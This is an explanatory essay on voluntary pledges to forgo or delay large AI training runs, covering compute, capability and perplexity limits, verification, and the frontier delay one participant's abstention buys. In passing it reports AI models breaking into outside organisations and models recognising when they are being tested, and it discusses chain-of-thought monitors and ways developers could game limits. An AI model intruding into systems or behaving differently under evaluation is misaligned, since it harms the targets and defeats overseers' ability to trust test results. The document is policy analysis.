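# Whether to join a voluntary pledge to forgo large AI training runs when your own effect is small

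## Pledges not to run large AI trainings, and who is asked to join

An abstention pledge is a voluntary public promise not to start, or to delay, training AI models above a stated limit. AI researchers, and lately some AI companies, have proposed such restraint since 2023, usually arguing that safety work needs time to catch up with what the models can do. Companies, small research groups and individual employees could all join. Nearly all of them face the same difficulty, which is that the rest of the industry could continue at much the same speed without them.

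### What a large training run is

A model like those behind ChatGPT or Claude is a very large set of numbers, called weights, and training is the computation that sets them. Software feeds the model text and other data, checks how well it predicts what comes next, and adjusts the weights to make its predictions slightly better. The first stage, pretraining, gives the model its basic capabilities. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) describes it as the most expensive and time-consuming stage. Further training, called post-training, then turns the model into a useful assistant or teaches it to work through long problems. A large training run is one that produces a new model at or near the largest scale in use. The frontier consists of the most capable models at a given time and the developers able to build them.

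The usual measure of a run is its compute, the total number of arithmetic operations, or FLOP:

compute = number of chips × operations per chip per second × seconds

One hundred thousand chips that each sustain 10^15 operations a second for five months (about 1.3 × 10^7 seconds) perform roughly 1.3 × 10^27 FLOP. The speed per chip is a round figure for illustration, but the number of chips and the duration are realistic. William Fithian, a statistician at the University of California, Berkeley, and an outsider to OpenAI, told Nautilus that the company probably needed four to six months and more than 100,000 chips to train GPT-6 Astra, at a site larger than Central Park.

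A pledge that limits compute has practical advantages over one that limits the number of researchers or the abilities of the finished model. Frontier runs are few because few organisations have the hardware; by Fithian's account, all of China has less of it than OpenAI alone. Unlike ideas, the runs are also hard to hide, so outsiders have some hope of counting them. The chips are expensive capital goods, so manufacturers, buyers and tax authorities all hold records of them, and a developer can hardly tie up 100,000 chips for months while pretending to use them for something else.

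Compute is only a proxy for what worries people. One employee of METR, an organisation that tests AI models, thinks that a very large part of the recent acceleration in AI research comes from getting more out of each unit of compute. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, the newsletter writer thezvi quotes that remark and reads OpenAI's figures as showing that the company's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came almost entirely from post-training and reasoning methods. If that is right, a limit on pretraining alone would have slowed OpenAI only a little in those years.

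### What abstention is supposed to buy

Its proponents mainly want time, which a developer could use to protect its weights from thieves or to improve alignment, meaning how reliably a model does what people intend. Events in 2026 gave some support to these concerns. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* reports that OpenAI disclosed in July that its AI had broken into the start-up Hugging Face, and that Anthropic and Google each later said their models had broken into three organisations.

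Speed is also a concern. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, expects that AI could help bring fundamental advances in training methods as soon as 2027, and that these could outpace work on monitoring and safety, according to International Business Times Australia's *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026). The extreme form of this process is recursive self-improvement, in which models build better versions of themselves without human guidance. Someone can fear this without wanting development to stop. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has argued that a country that slows from "extremely fast" to "only somewhat fast" gives up little strategic advantage and may gain a great deal of safety, according to Los Angeles Times' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety*.

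All of these gains depend on what the leading laboratories do as a group. A laboratory that abstains can improve its own security whatever its rivals do, but it cannot give society more time to prepare for the next generation of models if another laboratory releases one on the original date.

### Unconditional, conditional and trial commitments

An unconditional pledge is a promise to abstain regardless of what others do. For example, a laboratory might pledge not to start any training run above 10^27 FLOP before 2028, even if every competitor does.

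In a conditional pledge, the participant promises to forgo large training runs if named others, or enough others, do the same. For example, a laboratory might promise not to start a large run for a year once its four largest rivals have signed the same pledge.

In a trial pause, a participant stops large training runs for a limited time without waiting for others, and resumes if they do not follow. For example, a laboratory could delay its next run for eight weeks, invite its rivals to do the same, and begin training in the ninth week if none has.

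These forms can also apply to states. Fithian and his co-author Wesley Holliday, a philosopher at Berkeley, studied a conditional plan in which the United States and China both want to pause if each can verify that the other is pausing. Holliday also told Nautilus that the United States could pause alone for a time and that this might interest China in joining. That would be a trial pause if it had an end date.

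A commitment also differs from an opinion about what would be desirable. *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, from thezvi, expresses the wish that Amodei would say whether he would favour an indefinite pause that included all relevant parties. A yes would reveal a good deal about his views, but it would not oblige Anthropic to do anything until the company promised to act on it.

### From March 2023 to November 2026

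- March 2023: more than 1,000 researchers and technology experts signed an open letter asking all AI laboratories to pause the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months.
- June 2026: Anthropic offered to slow down on condition that every rival did the same. The source for this is Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a hostile blog post, so the exact terms are uncertain.
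- August 18, 2026: OpenAI, in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, announced safeguards that would affect its pace of development; it had paused part of its training for two weeks.
- September 12, 2026: Amodei published an essay calling for a slower pace, and within nine hours the four biggest laboratories had endorsed the idea, by the count of Berkowitz (2026), in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*.
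- September 29, 2026: leading laboratories signed a voluntary accord at the White House to "self-police".
- Early October 2026: Fithian, Holliday and more than twenty colleagues published a plan for a ten-year halt to frontier training, enforced through chips that can run existing models but cannot practically train new ones.
- November 22, 2026: Pachocki proposed common limits that developers would commit not to cross until their means of monitoring AI had improved.
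- November 30, 2026: Amodei announced that Anthropic had put back the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks. On the same day OpenAI asked for shared standards in *People must remain in control of the future*.

Few of these entries record anyone giving up a training run. The clear cases are the pauses and delays that OpenAI and Anthropic each imposed on themselves, and in each case the company decided when to resume. The 2023 letter asked laboratories to stop, and signatories without a laboratory had no training runs to give up. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) describes Anthropic's promise to wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it for research on stronger models. The promise still allows the company to train such a model.

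Much of the rest consists of requests to governments. Amodei wants Congress to consider a wait of 60 to 90 days before a developer may use a new model to build the next, and he suggested giving the government authority to block training. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind endorsed a British call for a global pact on human control, and Mustafa Suleyman of Microsoft sees no way forward without regulation. Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026), a repost of an Axios article, collects these statements. They may be sincere, and a law could achieve far more than any single abstention. But a chief executive who asks for a law to stop every laboratory can keep training until it passes without breaking any promise. Amodei has been fairly open about this. In the same essay, he called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", though he added that Anthropic would stop if it came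 to believe safe development was impossible.

No joint pledge between laboratories to forgo training appears to be in force as of early December 2026. The closest thing is the White House accord, which OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, describes as an agreement to establish standards and best practices for safety. That falls short of a promise not to train. Pachocki's limits remain one company's proposal. The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI's Pachocki Proposes Perplexity as AI Safety Metric* (2026) found no other developer agreeing to them in either OpenAI's post or the news report it checked. OpenAI was still asking for shared standards eight days later. Outsiders cannot rule out a private understanding between companies, since it would leave no public trace, but a participant cannot count on one either.

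Competition law may be part of the reason. Amodei wants the American government to help frontier companies coordinate by granting them antitrust waivers, while Altman has said that OpenAI doesn't need to wait for an exemption before it works on safety. Anyone deciding in December 2026 is considering either a pledge made alone or a joint pledge that may still be offered.

### Three participants

The leading developer is three months ahead of its nearest rival. That lead is plausible. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces a passage in which Amodei writes that American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart. This developer can cancel or delay a real frontier run, so its pledge would constrain it from the first day. It also has the most to lose. If it abstained for the six months that the 2023 letter asked for while its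 rival kept up its pace, it would return about three months behind, probably with fewer customers and less influence over the standards that other companies adopt.

The small developer is about a year behind and cannot afford a frontier-scale run, so a pledge with a high limit would not constrain it for now. But joining would give up the chance to grow past the limit later, which investors may care about. The developer may also suspect the people who draw up the terms. Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian AI company Cohere, objected in September that a handful of powerful laboratories from one country would be setting the limits for everybody. David Sacks, co-chair of the American president's science and technology council, has made the related complaint that large laboratories can absorb the fixed costs of Amodei's proposed legislation and small ones cannot. A small developer could reasonably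 ask whether a pledge that demands audits would have the same problem.

An employee of a frontier laboratory, one among thousands, can sign a public statement, refuse certain work or resign, but cannot stop a run alone. Ya Libnan cites reporting that many people at OpenAI and Anthropic believe their companies can no longer safely release their most powerful internal models, and that some want to stop training new ones entirely. An Anthropic researcher resigned with a public warning shortly before the chief executives' statements in September. Anthropic has moved dozens of engineers from capabilities to safety-related teams and is transferring more than 100 others, according to UA.News. With a staff that large, a manager can probably replace one person who leaves. That person may lose a salary, unvested shares and any influence over how colleagues do the work.

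### The puzzle

Any of the three could ask why they should join, and on what grounds anyone could blame them for not joining, if joining means giving something up and frontier AI advances at the same speed either way.

The question still arises for someone who thinks the danger is enormous. Let B be the value of slower progress at the frontier, c the loss from joining, and p the probability that this one participant's decision brings about the slowdown. If nothing else counts, joining is worthwhile only when p × B is greater than c. If p is zero, even a small loss is enough to make joining not worthwhile, however large the participant thinks B is.

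A participant who stays out saves c whether or not enough others join to slow the frontier. If enough join, it slows without this participant, and if too few do, it speeds on regardless. The exception is the case in which exactly one more member would make the pledge work, which the assumption that joining changes nothing rules out. The participant can agree that the pledge would fail if everyone reasoned this way, and that everyone would be better off if all abstained, but this doesn't change the argument because no participant chooses for everyone.

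The same assumption protects a developer that declines to join from the most familiar kind of blame, which is blame for causing a harm or failing to prevent one. The developer has broken no promise, since it made none, and by hypothesis it has not brought a dangerous model any closer. It might even spend the money it saved on safety research, and then claim to have done more good than a member whose abstention changed nothing. A critic would have to show that the assumption is false in this developer's case, or find a reason to join or a ground for complaint that does not depend on changing how fast the frontier advances.

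## Reading the terms of the pledge

A participant can't estimate what abstaining would change until it knows what the pledge would stop it from doing. Two pledges with the headline "no frontier training in 2027" can be worded so differently that one would halt most of a laboratory's research and the other wouldn't change its plans. The wording also determines whether outsiders could tell if a member had kept its promise.

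### Six questions about the text

The table gives a weak and a strong answer to each question. The wording is invented and the figures are only for illustration.

| Question | Weak drafting | Strong drafting |
|---|---|---|
| What does the pledge limit? | "Our largest pretraining runs" | "All training that contributes to one model's weights, including post-training and training on top of an older model" |
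| Above what level? | "Models well beyond today's" | "10^27 FLOP in total, falling by two-thirds each year" |
| For how long? | "Until safety has caught up" | "Until 1 January 2029, or earlier if a model passes the tests in the annex" |
| Who decides when it ends? | "Each member, in its own judgement" | "A panel on which no member has a vote" |
| Who can check? | "Members will report on their own compliance" | "An auditor with access to the job logs of every large cluster, free to publish" |
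| What does a breach cost? | "We expect members to act in good faith" | "The member loses a deposit of $500 million, and the auditor announces the breach within a week" |

Strong wording makes a pledge harder to join, so a participant should not always accept it. The small developer, for example, could hardly afford such a deposit. But one weak term can cancel several strong ones. A precise limit and a respected auditor achieve little if each member may declare the pledge over whenever it likes.

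The pledge's duration is especially hard to draft. Hahn's *Anthropic’s call for AI development pause deserves attention* criticises the company's June 2026 appeal for omitting the terms that Anthropic accepted a pause needs to be believed: its trigger, the condition for resuming and the judge of both. A fixed end date is clear, but it may arrive before anything has improved. A safety condition with no date relies on evidence that may not be available. In a comment on Davidmanheim's *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (2026), Zach Stein-Perlman doubts that anyone knows how to get strong evidence that resuming is safe, or will soon find out. If he is right, a strict member would never restart and a lenient one could restart at once, each believing that it had kept its word. Combining a date with tests avoids the worst of both approaches.

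Most experts in *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (2025) thought a company that exceeds a threshold should disclose this publicly and inform key stakeholders, but they did not agree on further measures. Publicity is probably the strongest reliable penalty for breaking a voluntary pledge, and it depends on somebody discovering the breach.

### Limits in FLOP

A compute limit is the simplest kind of limit to apply. A developer can calculate a run's total compute before training starts, and an auditor with the logs can check the figure afterwards, without anyone having to agree on what the finished model can do.

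The main weakness is that a fixed limit loses force over time. Better data, model designs and training methods let developers reach the same capability with fewer operations. If efficiency improves by a factor g each year, then after t years a run of C FLOP does what a larger run did at the start:

equivalent compute = C × g^t

If efficiency improves threefold each year, g is 3, and after two years the same compute does what nine times as much did at the start. A pledge that still allowed 10^27 FLOP would then allow a model that once needed 9 × 10^27. To keep the permitted capability constant, members would have to lower the limit to about 1.1 × 10^26 FLOP.

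The result depends heavily on the rate. Twofold annual improvement gives a factor of 4 after two years, and fivefold gives 25. The figures that companies and evaluators publish vary much more, partly because they measure other things. OpenAI's *AI progress and recommendations* estimates that the cost of a given level of intelligence has fallen about 40-fold a year. But that is the price of using models, which can fall without any gain in training efficiency if chips get cheaper or a developer runs finished models more efficiently. Someone who mistook it for training efficiency would conclude that a limit weakens by a factor of 1,600 in two years.

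The rate may also be rising. Tech Trenches reports that METR, after eleven weeks inside Anthropic, estimated that capability on well-specified tasks was improving about twice as fast as before, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR was not measuring training efficiency, but if efficiency had been improving threefold a year and sped up in the same proportion, the two-year factor would go from 9 to 81, with a range of 17 to 729. With so much uncertainty, a drafter in 2026 can't choose the right limit for 2028. A short pledge that members must renew, or a limit that an outside body lowers each year, would be safer than a single fixed limit.

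### Limits on measured capability

The alternative is to limit what models can do. Members could promise, for example, not to train a model that can complete a month of AI research without help. More efficient training wouldn't weaken this promise, because it applies regardless of how much compute the model needs.

Amodei prefers capability thresholds to compute caps. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* reports that he wants a qualified agency to set the thresholds and block models that pass them without matching improvements in safety. He did not specify values for the thresholds. NDTV Profit's *A 90-Day Wait Before AI Can Build Better AI?* describes the idea as a system of checkpoints, in which a developer whose model reaches a threshold must show evidence of specific safety properties before advancing or deploying it.

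A pledge that sets its limit by what a model can do works better as a promise about what to do with the model than as a promise not to begin a run. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* points out that developers often learn what a new model can do only after they have built it. A member could start a run in good faith and discover at the end that it had broken the pledge. It would then have the model and be strongly tempted to dispute the test.

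A capability limit would leave room to argue over whether a developer had crossed it. Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, found that the thresholds frontier companies publish differ so much that third parties struggle to verify whether a company has crossed one. *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* warns that companies may underestimate risks, intentionally or not, to stay below a limit. Models are also getting better at recognising when they are being tested, which makes a low score less reassuring. A capability limit therefore needs a named test, run by someone other than the developer.

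### Limits on perplexity

Perplexity measures how well a model predicts the next piece of text. Language models read text as tokens, which are words or parts of words, and give each possible next token a probability. A tester takes a text that the model did not see in training and records the probability it gave to each token that actually came next. If p(i) is that probability for token i and the text has N tokens, then:

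log-perplexity = −(1/N) × [ln p(1) + ln p(2) + ... + ln p(N)]

Suppose the text has three tokens and the model gave them probabilities of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.8. The log-perplexity is about 0.77. The perplexity is e^0.77, or about 2.15, so the model was about as uncertain as if it were choosing between 2.15 equally likely tokens. Lower perplexity is better, so a perplexity limit forbids a developer from going below a certain score.

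OpenAI measures its models on a fixed snapshot of its own code, which it keeps out of training, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit*. GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits* reports that the company saw transformative abilities in cybersecurity and mathematics emerge at scores below 0.8, and groundbreaking mathematical results after an upgrade to a model scoring about 0.76.

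A perplexity limit has an advantage over a FLOP limit. A better training method lowers perplexity even if compute stays the same, so efficiency gains bring a developer closer to the limit rather than helping the developer get around it. The developer can also track perplexity during a run and stop before crossing the limit.

Comparing companies is harder, because they cut text into tokens differently. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well overall, so the sum in brackets is −800 for both. The first model's developer divides the passage into 1,000 tokens and reports 0.80. The second model's developer divides it into 1,250 and reports 0.64. A limit of 0.70 would stop only the second, though neither model is better. Davidmanheim thinks this would affect Anthropic, which uses many more tokens per word than OpenAI.

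Measuring per byte of text would remove that difference. Thezvi reports that Mustafa Suleyman of Microsoft suggested this when he published a score of 0.819 for his company's MAI-2 Base. Microsoft could compare itself directly with OpenAI only because the two companies use the same tokenizer and OpenAI gave Microsoft access to the test data. A wider pledge would need a shared test set that no member trains on.

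Mint's *What is perplexity metric* reproduces several weaknesses of the measure that Pachocki himself listed. Chain-of-thought reasoning, in which a model works through a problem in writing before it answers, greatly increases capability without lowering the score. Nobody knows the lowest possible score, and near that floor, small improvements would correspond to larger leaps in intelligence. Limits set at equal intervals would therefore allow larger and larger leaps.

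Developers could also cheat. Stein-Perlman argues that it must be easy to make a model's perplexity worse while barely harming the abilities its developer cares about. Davidmanheim agrees that deliberately sabotaging the score would be trivial, but thinks perplexity is harder to game than most plausible alternatives. Both think a limit on pretraining alone is inadequate, which seems the more serious objection.

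### What a ban on pretraining leaves open

A developer that gives up pretraining can still improve its models a lot with reinforcement learning, a kind of post-training. The model attempts many problems, software scores the attempts, and training adjusts the weights to make successful approaches more likely. thezvi notes that, by OpenAI's own figures, GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 have similar perplexity scores, though they came out nearly three years apart. In 2023, OpenAI could have accepted a perplexity limit just below GPT-4's score and still have built something close to GPT-5.2.

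Small-scale research could continue too. A laboratory can test new methods on small models, each far below any limit, and save the improvements for later. If efficiency triples each year, a developer that resumed after a one-year ban could get three times as much from its first run as it would have when the ban began, even with no new chips. Stein-Perlman makes this objection to limits on models generally. He would limit AI research itself, and he ranks caps on compute first and delays before deployment second. He adds that if China stole the accumulated methods, the pause would probably end suddenly.

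The developer can also make heavier use of existing models by running more copies, letting them reason for longer, or having them write research code. A ban on pretraining might encourage this by freeing chips. If a laboratory had reserved 60 per cent of its compute for the cancelled run, it could immediately use that compute for reinforcement learning.

To close these gaps, the pledge would have to limit all the compute that a member uses to make models more capable, whatever the method. Members would give up far more than they would by skipping a pretraining run, and the auditor would have to distinguish capability research from safety research. A participant can reasonably prefer a narrower pledge but should count only the delay that the narrower pledge would cause.

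### Pachocki's common limits

Pachocki's post *Perplexity and Intelligence* (22 November 2026) is more an invitation to write a pledge than a pledge itself. He recommends perplexity as a metric for comparing developers and informing shared safety standards. He published OpenAI's figures as a first step, although they give competitors a clearer view of the company's position.

He then proposes limits "based on perplexity and other measurements" that would hold until monitoring reached a concrete milestone. His example is a successor to chain-of-thought monitors, which read a model's written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour. He also wants developers to agree on how to evaluate the coming models, and how to test the safety arguments for them, before anyone uses one.

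Most of the six questions have no answer yet. Pachocki did not list the other measurements. He expects new transformative capabilities when log-perplexity reaches about 0.68 to 0.70, but that range is a forecast, not the proposed limit. PYMNTS found no first limit or date. International Business Times Australia, citing Reuters, reports that he did not specify the milestone, how to measure it or who would verify it, and that enforcement is unresolved. According to Davidmanheim, three people at OpenAI responded to criticism by saying that this was not yet a specific proposal.

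That is fair enough for an opening offer, but a participant can't yet accept or refuse it. A version it could judge might read: "No member will use a base model that scores below 0.70 on the shared test, adjusted for tokenizer, until an independent panel finds that a new monitor detects 95 per cent of planted sabotage." The limit would also matter commercially. OpenAI has already reached 0.76 or lower, while Microsoft reported 0.819, so under a limit of 0.70 Microsoft could catch up before either had to stop.

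### Anthropic's six-week delay

In the passage that StanislavKrym reproduces, Amodei writes that Anthropic wanted a higher standard of alignment and security for its next generation of models than it had at the time. The company therefore moved pretraining of its next model from November to January, mainly to make the model's weights more secure and improve its alignment. He denies that any incident, or credible concern about one, prompted the delay. Lotz reports that he would postpone the run further if necessary.

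The delay applies to pretraining of one model. Amodei did not announce a halt to post-training, small experiments or the use of existing models in research, and he still rejects a general pause in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). Anthropic also continued to release products, including Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November, though it held some newer models back from general release until it had better safeguards against misuse, according to Tech Trenches. By its own count, the company has found and fixed more than 18,000 internal security problems, which is some evidence that it is using the time as it said it would.

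The 14-day rule instead restricts research with a new model. Under the wording quoted in Häggström (2026), *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Anthropic won't use the new model during the wait for research aimed at making future models more capable. Work on alignment, security and safety is exempt. Researchers can keep using the previous model for capabilities work, so they lose only the advantage of the new one.

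Häggström finds the waiting period absurdly short. He assumes, optimistically in his view, that six more generations of Claude would come between a take-off in self-improvement and the point he fears. The waiting periods would then add up to 84 days, and the real delay would be shorter because other research continues. The 60 to 90 days that Amodei wants from Congress would add up to 360 to 540 days. The voluntary rule is also not permanent. Diario TI notes that Amodei presents all these measures as experiments.

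By the table's criteria, the delay has a clear subject and a minimum length, but Anthropic itself decides when its security and alignment are good enough for pretraining to begin, and a breach carries no stated penalty.

### Whether anyone could check

The blog Tech Trenches objects that outsiders cannot verify the delay, because nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date or will see pretraining start. Outsiders cannot verify the 14 days either. Anthropic itself draws the line between capabilities research and safety research, and Amodei does not say that anyone will log which jobs use the new model.

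But by the same blog's account, Anthropic had already disclosed a delay in its share prospectus of 26 October, where a false statement would be legally risky. It told investors that it had put back the pretraining of a new model by over a month to protect its weights from theft. Tech Trenches, though hostile, concludes from the legal risk that Anthropic probably did delay something. The decision was therefore more than a month old when Amodei announced it in November, so he was reporting past restraint rather than making a new promise. thezvi also quotes a line from the prospectus stating that the call to pace the frontier "does not describe our own model development or release timelines".

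A more modest doubt is that Anthropic might have had little to pretrain in those weeks anyway. A commenter under StanislavKrym's post asks whether the company had just finished pretraining some models and would naturally turn to post-training. Another replies that an employee would probably expose an outright sham. That seems right if Anthropic had secretly started a run, since many people would know. It is less convincing if the schedule already had a gap in those weeks, because staff might disagree about what the schedule had been.

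Outsiders can count chips much more easily than they can tell what the chips are doing. They could easily confirm from power use that a laboratory had switched off a data centre. But a laboratory that gave up only pretraining could keep the same machines busy with reinforcement learning, which would look the same from outside. A narrow ban therefore needs more intrusive inspection than a broad one.

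In *Import AI 468*, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark (2026) argues that any hope of slowing AI depends on companies sharing information about their development and on tools that can verify what they share. Embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside a laboratory with access like an employee's, could supply some of this, for instance by comparing a training run's planned start date with the job logs. thezvi reports that the laboratories have let evaluators in but, partly to protect intellectual property, have not given them the full access the laboratories promised. According to Tech Trenches, after METR spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, the company redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative.

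### What the terms mean for the small developer

Suppose the small developer's largest run uses 10^26 FLOP and its compute doubles each year. It would take about 3.3 years to reach 10^27 FLOP, so a two-year pledge not to exceed that limit would not require it to forgo any training, though it might have to pay for audits.

A capability limit could be much harsher for the same company. Suppose the threshold is what 10^27 FLOP can achieve today, and efficiency grows threefold a year on top of the doubling of compute. The company's effective compute would then grow sixfold a year and reach the threshold in about 15 months, so it would have to hold back for the last nine months of the pledge. A perplexity limit would have a similar effect, provided the efficiency gains came in pretraining.

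The developer should therefore compare its own plans with the pledge's text before it discusses sacrifice or principle. If it could never reach the limit while the pledge lasts, joining wouldn't restrict it, and it can't honestly claim that signing means giving up a large training run. It could show real restraint by accepting a lower limit. If that limit were 3 × 10^26 FLOP and its compute kept doubling every year, it would have to start turning down runs after about 19 months.

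## Estimating what one participant's abstention changes

The direct effect of joining is the change in when the frontier reaches a given capability. To estimate it, a participant can measure its lead over its nearest rival, work out how much progress it would actually lose by joining, and adjust for what rivals would lose or gain. The estimate assumes that the participant's choice doesn't affect whether anyone else joins.

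### The lead and the length of the stop

Suppose a developer leads its nearest rival by L months and stops for T months, while every rival carries on at its old speed. At the end of the stop, the developer is T months behind its original schedule. The rival is L months behind that same schedule, as it always was. Whichever is further ahead sets the frontier, so:

delay to the frontier = the smaller of L and T

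The leading developer is three months ahead of its nearest rival. If it stops for six weeks, nobody overtakes it and the frontier is delayed by six weeks. If it stops for six months, the rival catches up after three months and then advances the frontier itself, so the delay is only three months. The small developer is a year behind, so L is zero and its stopping doesn't delay the frontier, however long it stops.

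Amodei reasoned the same way about countries in his first essay on pacing. Qian, in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, quotes his warning that if democracies slow down by more than their lead, projects associated with the Chinese Communist Party will pull ahead. In a passage reproduced by StanislavKrym, Amodei says American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models, but that this is still longer than their usual lead over each other. All the American companies together could therefore delay the frontier for longer than any of them could alone, and a company deciding alone has to estimate its effect from its smaller lead over the other American companies.

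The lead-and-delay model requires the forward-looking gap, which is how long the follower will take to reach the leader's present capability. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* distinguishes this from the backward-looking gap, which is how long ago the leader had the follower's present capability. Most published figures look backward, so they can mislead here. For example, 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* reports that China's best models score about as well as American models did six and a half months earlier. If a rival is three months behind on the backward measure but progresses half as fast as the leader, it needs six months to reach the leader's present capability, so a six-month stop would delay the frontier by the full six months. The forward-looking gap is less certain, however, because it is a forecast.

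### How much progress a stop costs

T should count months of lost progress, which can be far fewer than the calendar months of delay. Amodei called Anthropic's six-week delay "very substantial" for companies so close together. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, modelled a six-week pretraining delay during which other research continues, and estimated that it would delay dangerous capabilities by a median of only two or three days. He thinks the true figure is slightly higher. According to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026), Amodei acknowledges that smaller-scale research has continued and will offset part of the delay, though by no means all.

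The two men's estimates may be more compatible than they look, because the next model could arrive six weeks late while capabilities that depend on several further rounds of research arrive almost on time. For someone who joins a pledge to gain time before those later capabilities, a figure closer to Lifland's is the better estimate.

Waiting before using new models for research also delays progress by less than the total time spent waiting. Gould and Bostock (2026) estimate in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* that a 14-day wait after each new model would delay superintelligence by 37 days, and a 60-day wait by 126. Over Häggström's six generations, the waits themselves would total 84 and 360 days. The delays are shorter because researchers keep working with the previous model, which is only slightly worse. Lifland expects the 14-day wait to delay the automation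 of nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks. His estimate is only weak confirmation, since both estimates come from forecasting models built by his group, the AI Futures Project.

A pause does not slow a developer that had no run planned for that period. Astral Codex Ten's *Pause For Thought* reports that most people in a 2023 debate made this objection to the six-month pause proposed in the open letter, because they expected companies to need longer than that to prepare their next big run. Chips also keep improving during a pause, so the first run afterwards can be larger and make up some of the lost progress.

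Stopping might prevent a longer interruption later. *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack, 2026) points out that failed runs, forced pauses and a cancelled release have set OpenAI back weeks to months. If a developer avoids such setbacks by slowing down, its abstention delays the frontier less than it appears to, but the developer also gives up less.

### Followers that copy the leader

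Rivals get part of their speed from the leader, but the simple model assumes that they keep all of it when the leader stops. They learn from the leader which ideas work, hire people who have used those ideas, and train on the leader's output. This last practice is called distillation, which the think tank CNAS (2026) defines as prompting one model and using its responses to train another. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) gives an example of a copied idea. After OpenAI released o1, the first reasoning model, several laboratories followed with their own within months, sometimes using several times less training compute.

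In December 2026, the newsletter ChinaTalk considered what would happen to Chinese AI if the United States slowed down. It cites Epoch AI's finding that Chinese models have trailed the American frontier by about seven months on average. It also cites IFP, an American think tank, which estimates that the top American laboratories have about 16 times as much compute as the Chinese ones. On past trends, that should give them a lead of about 13 months, but IFP estimates that distillation shortens it by about six and a half months. ChinaTalk therefore puts the Chinese lag at six to seven months with fast-following and 13 to 14 without it. It suspects that fast-following saves somewhat more time than IFP estimates, because followers can also buy training data and practice tasks cheaply a few months after the leaders.

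ChinaTalk expects that limits on compute or on automated research would shrink the United States' lead but probably not eliminate it. Delaying the release of finished models longer might leave the gap unchanged, because Chinese laboratories would also wait longer for models to copy. If copying American models gives Chinese laboratories six months of progress, and American laboratories wait an extra six months before each release, Chinese laboratories lose about six months of new models to learn from.

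These estimates depend heavily on the compute gap and on a few distillation experiments. Parrack puts the American advantage in compute at nine to one. If every doubling of compute adds the same number of months, and a 16-fold advantage is worth 13 months, then a ninefold advantage is worth about ten. That would leave only about three months for copying to explain. Saif Khan of the Centre for Technology & Statecraft estimates that the gap could almost double without distillation, though Hindustan Times' *China increasingly depends on copying American AI* puts the present gap at only three to six months.

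Copying may also be getting harder. Anthropic says early evidence suggests that its new defences have cut the data distillers collect by 90 to 99 per cent, though it expects attackers to find ways around them. ChinaTalk notes that customers can still see a model's actions when it writes code, even if the developer hides its reasoning. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* reports an estimate that the Chinese lag could grow to nine months if distillation becomes harder. When the leader stops, it slows a follower less if that follower can already no longer use the leader's outputs.

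A leading laboratory considering a pledge alone can't directly apply ChinaTalk's result, which assumes that American laboratories slow down together. If only one stops, Chinese followers can copy the others. tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026), in *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question for pacing*, recommend separating the capabilities a follower develops itself from those it derives from the leader, then asking what the gap would be if the leader slowed. The same question applies to the nearest American rival.

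That rival can keep copying the leader's existing models until it draws level, and only then does it run out of things to copy. Zhang Yiming, the founder of ByteDance, reportedly made a similar point when he banned his AI laboratory from distilling other companies' models. AI Under Heaven's *The Imitation Trap* cites a Chinese account in which he said that distillation could keep closing the gap but would hardly allow ByteDance to surpass the leader. If a share f of the rival's speed depends on having someone ahead to copy, the model becomes:

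delay to the frontier = L + f × (T − L), when T is longer than L

With a lead of three months and f equal to one third, a six-month stop delays the frontier by four months instead of three. A six-week stop still delays it by six weeks. There is little evidence on f for the leading American companies. Epoch AI notes that ideas and staff move in both directions, so f could be well below the value inferred from the Chinese figures.

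A stop could also slow followers if the leader uses the time to secure its weights, as Anthropic says it is doing. Parrack argues that a lead means little while a rival can steal it overnight. Preventing one theft could delay a follower by months, but nobody can know in advance whether a theft would succeed without the added security.

### Chips, staff and customers that move to rivals

Rivals could also speed up by taking resources the abstaining developer no longer uses, but the developer would probably keep most of the freed chips. In Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, Josh You of Epoch AI said that a run of 10^27 FLOP in 2025 would have occupied around half of OpenAI's chips for three months. OpenAI also needed those chips to serve users and run experiments, so it could easily have used them for that instead.

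A developer that abstains might let its chip rental contract lapse, and a rival could then rent the same chips. US law can prevent this if the rival is Chinese, but the same rules would not stop an American company. Tom's Hardware reported that after the US tightened its rules on renting to Chinese companies, the Chinese developer Zhipu postponed releases for lack of chips, even though data centres elsewhere in Asia had spare capacity.

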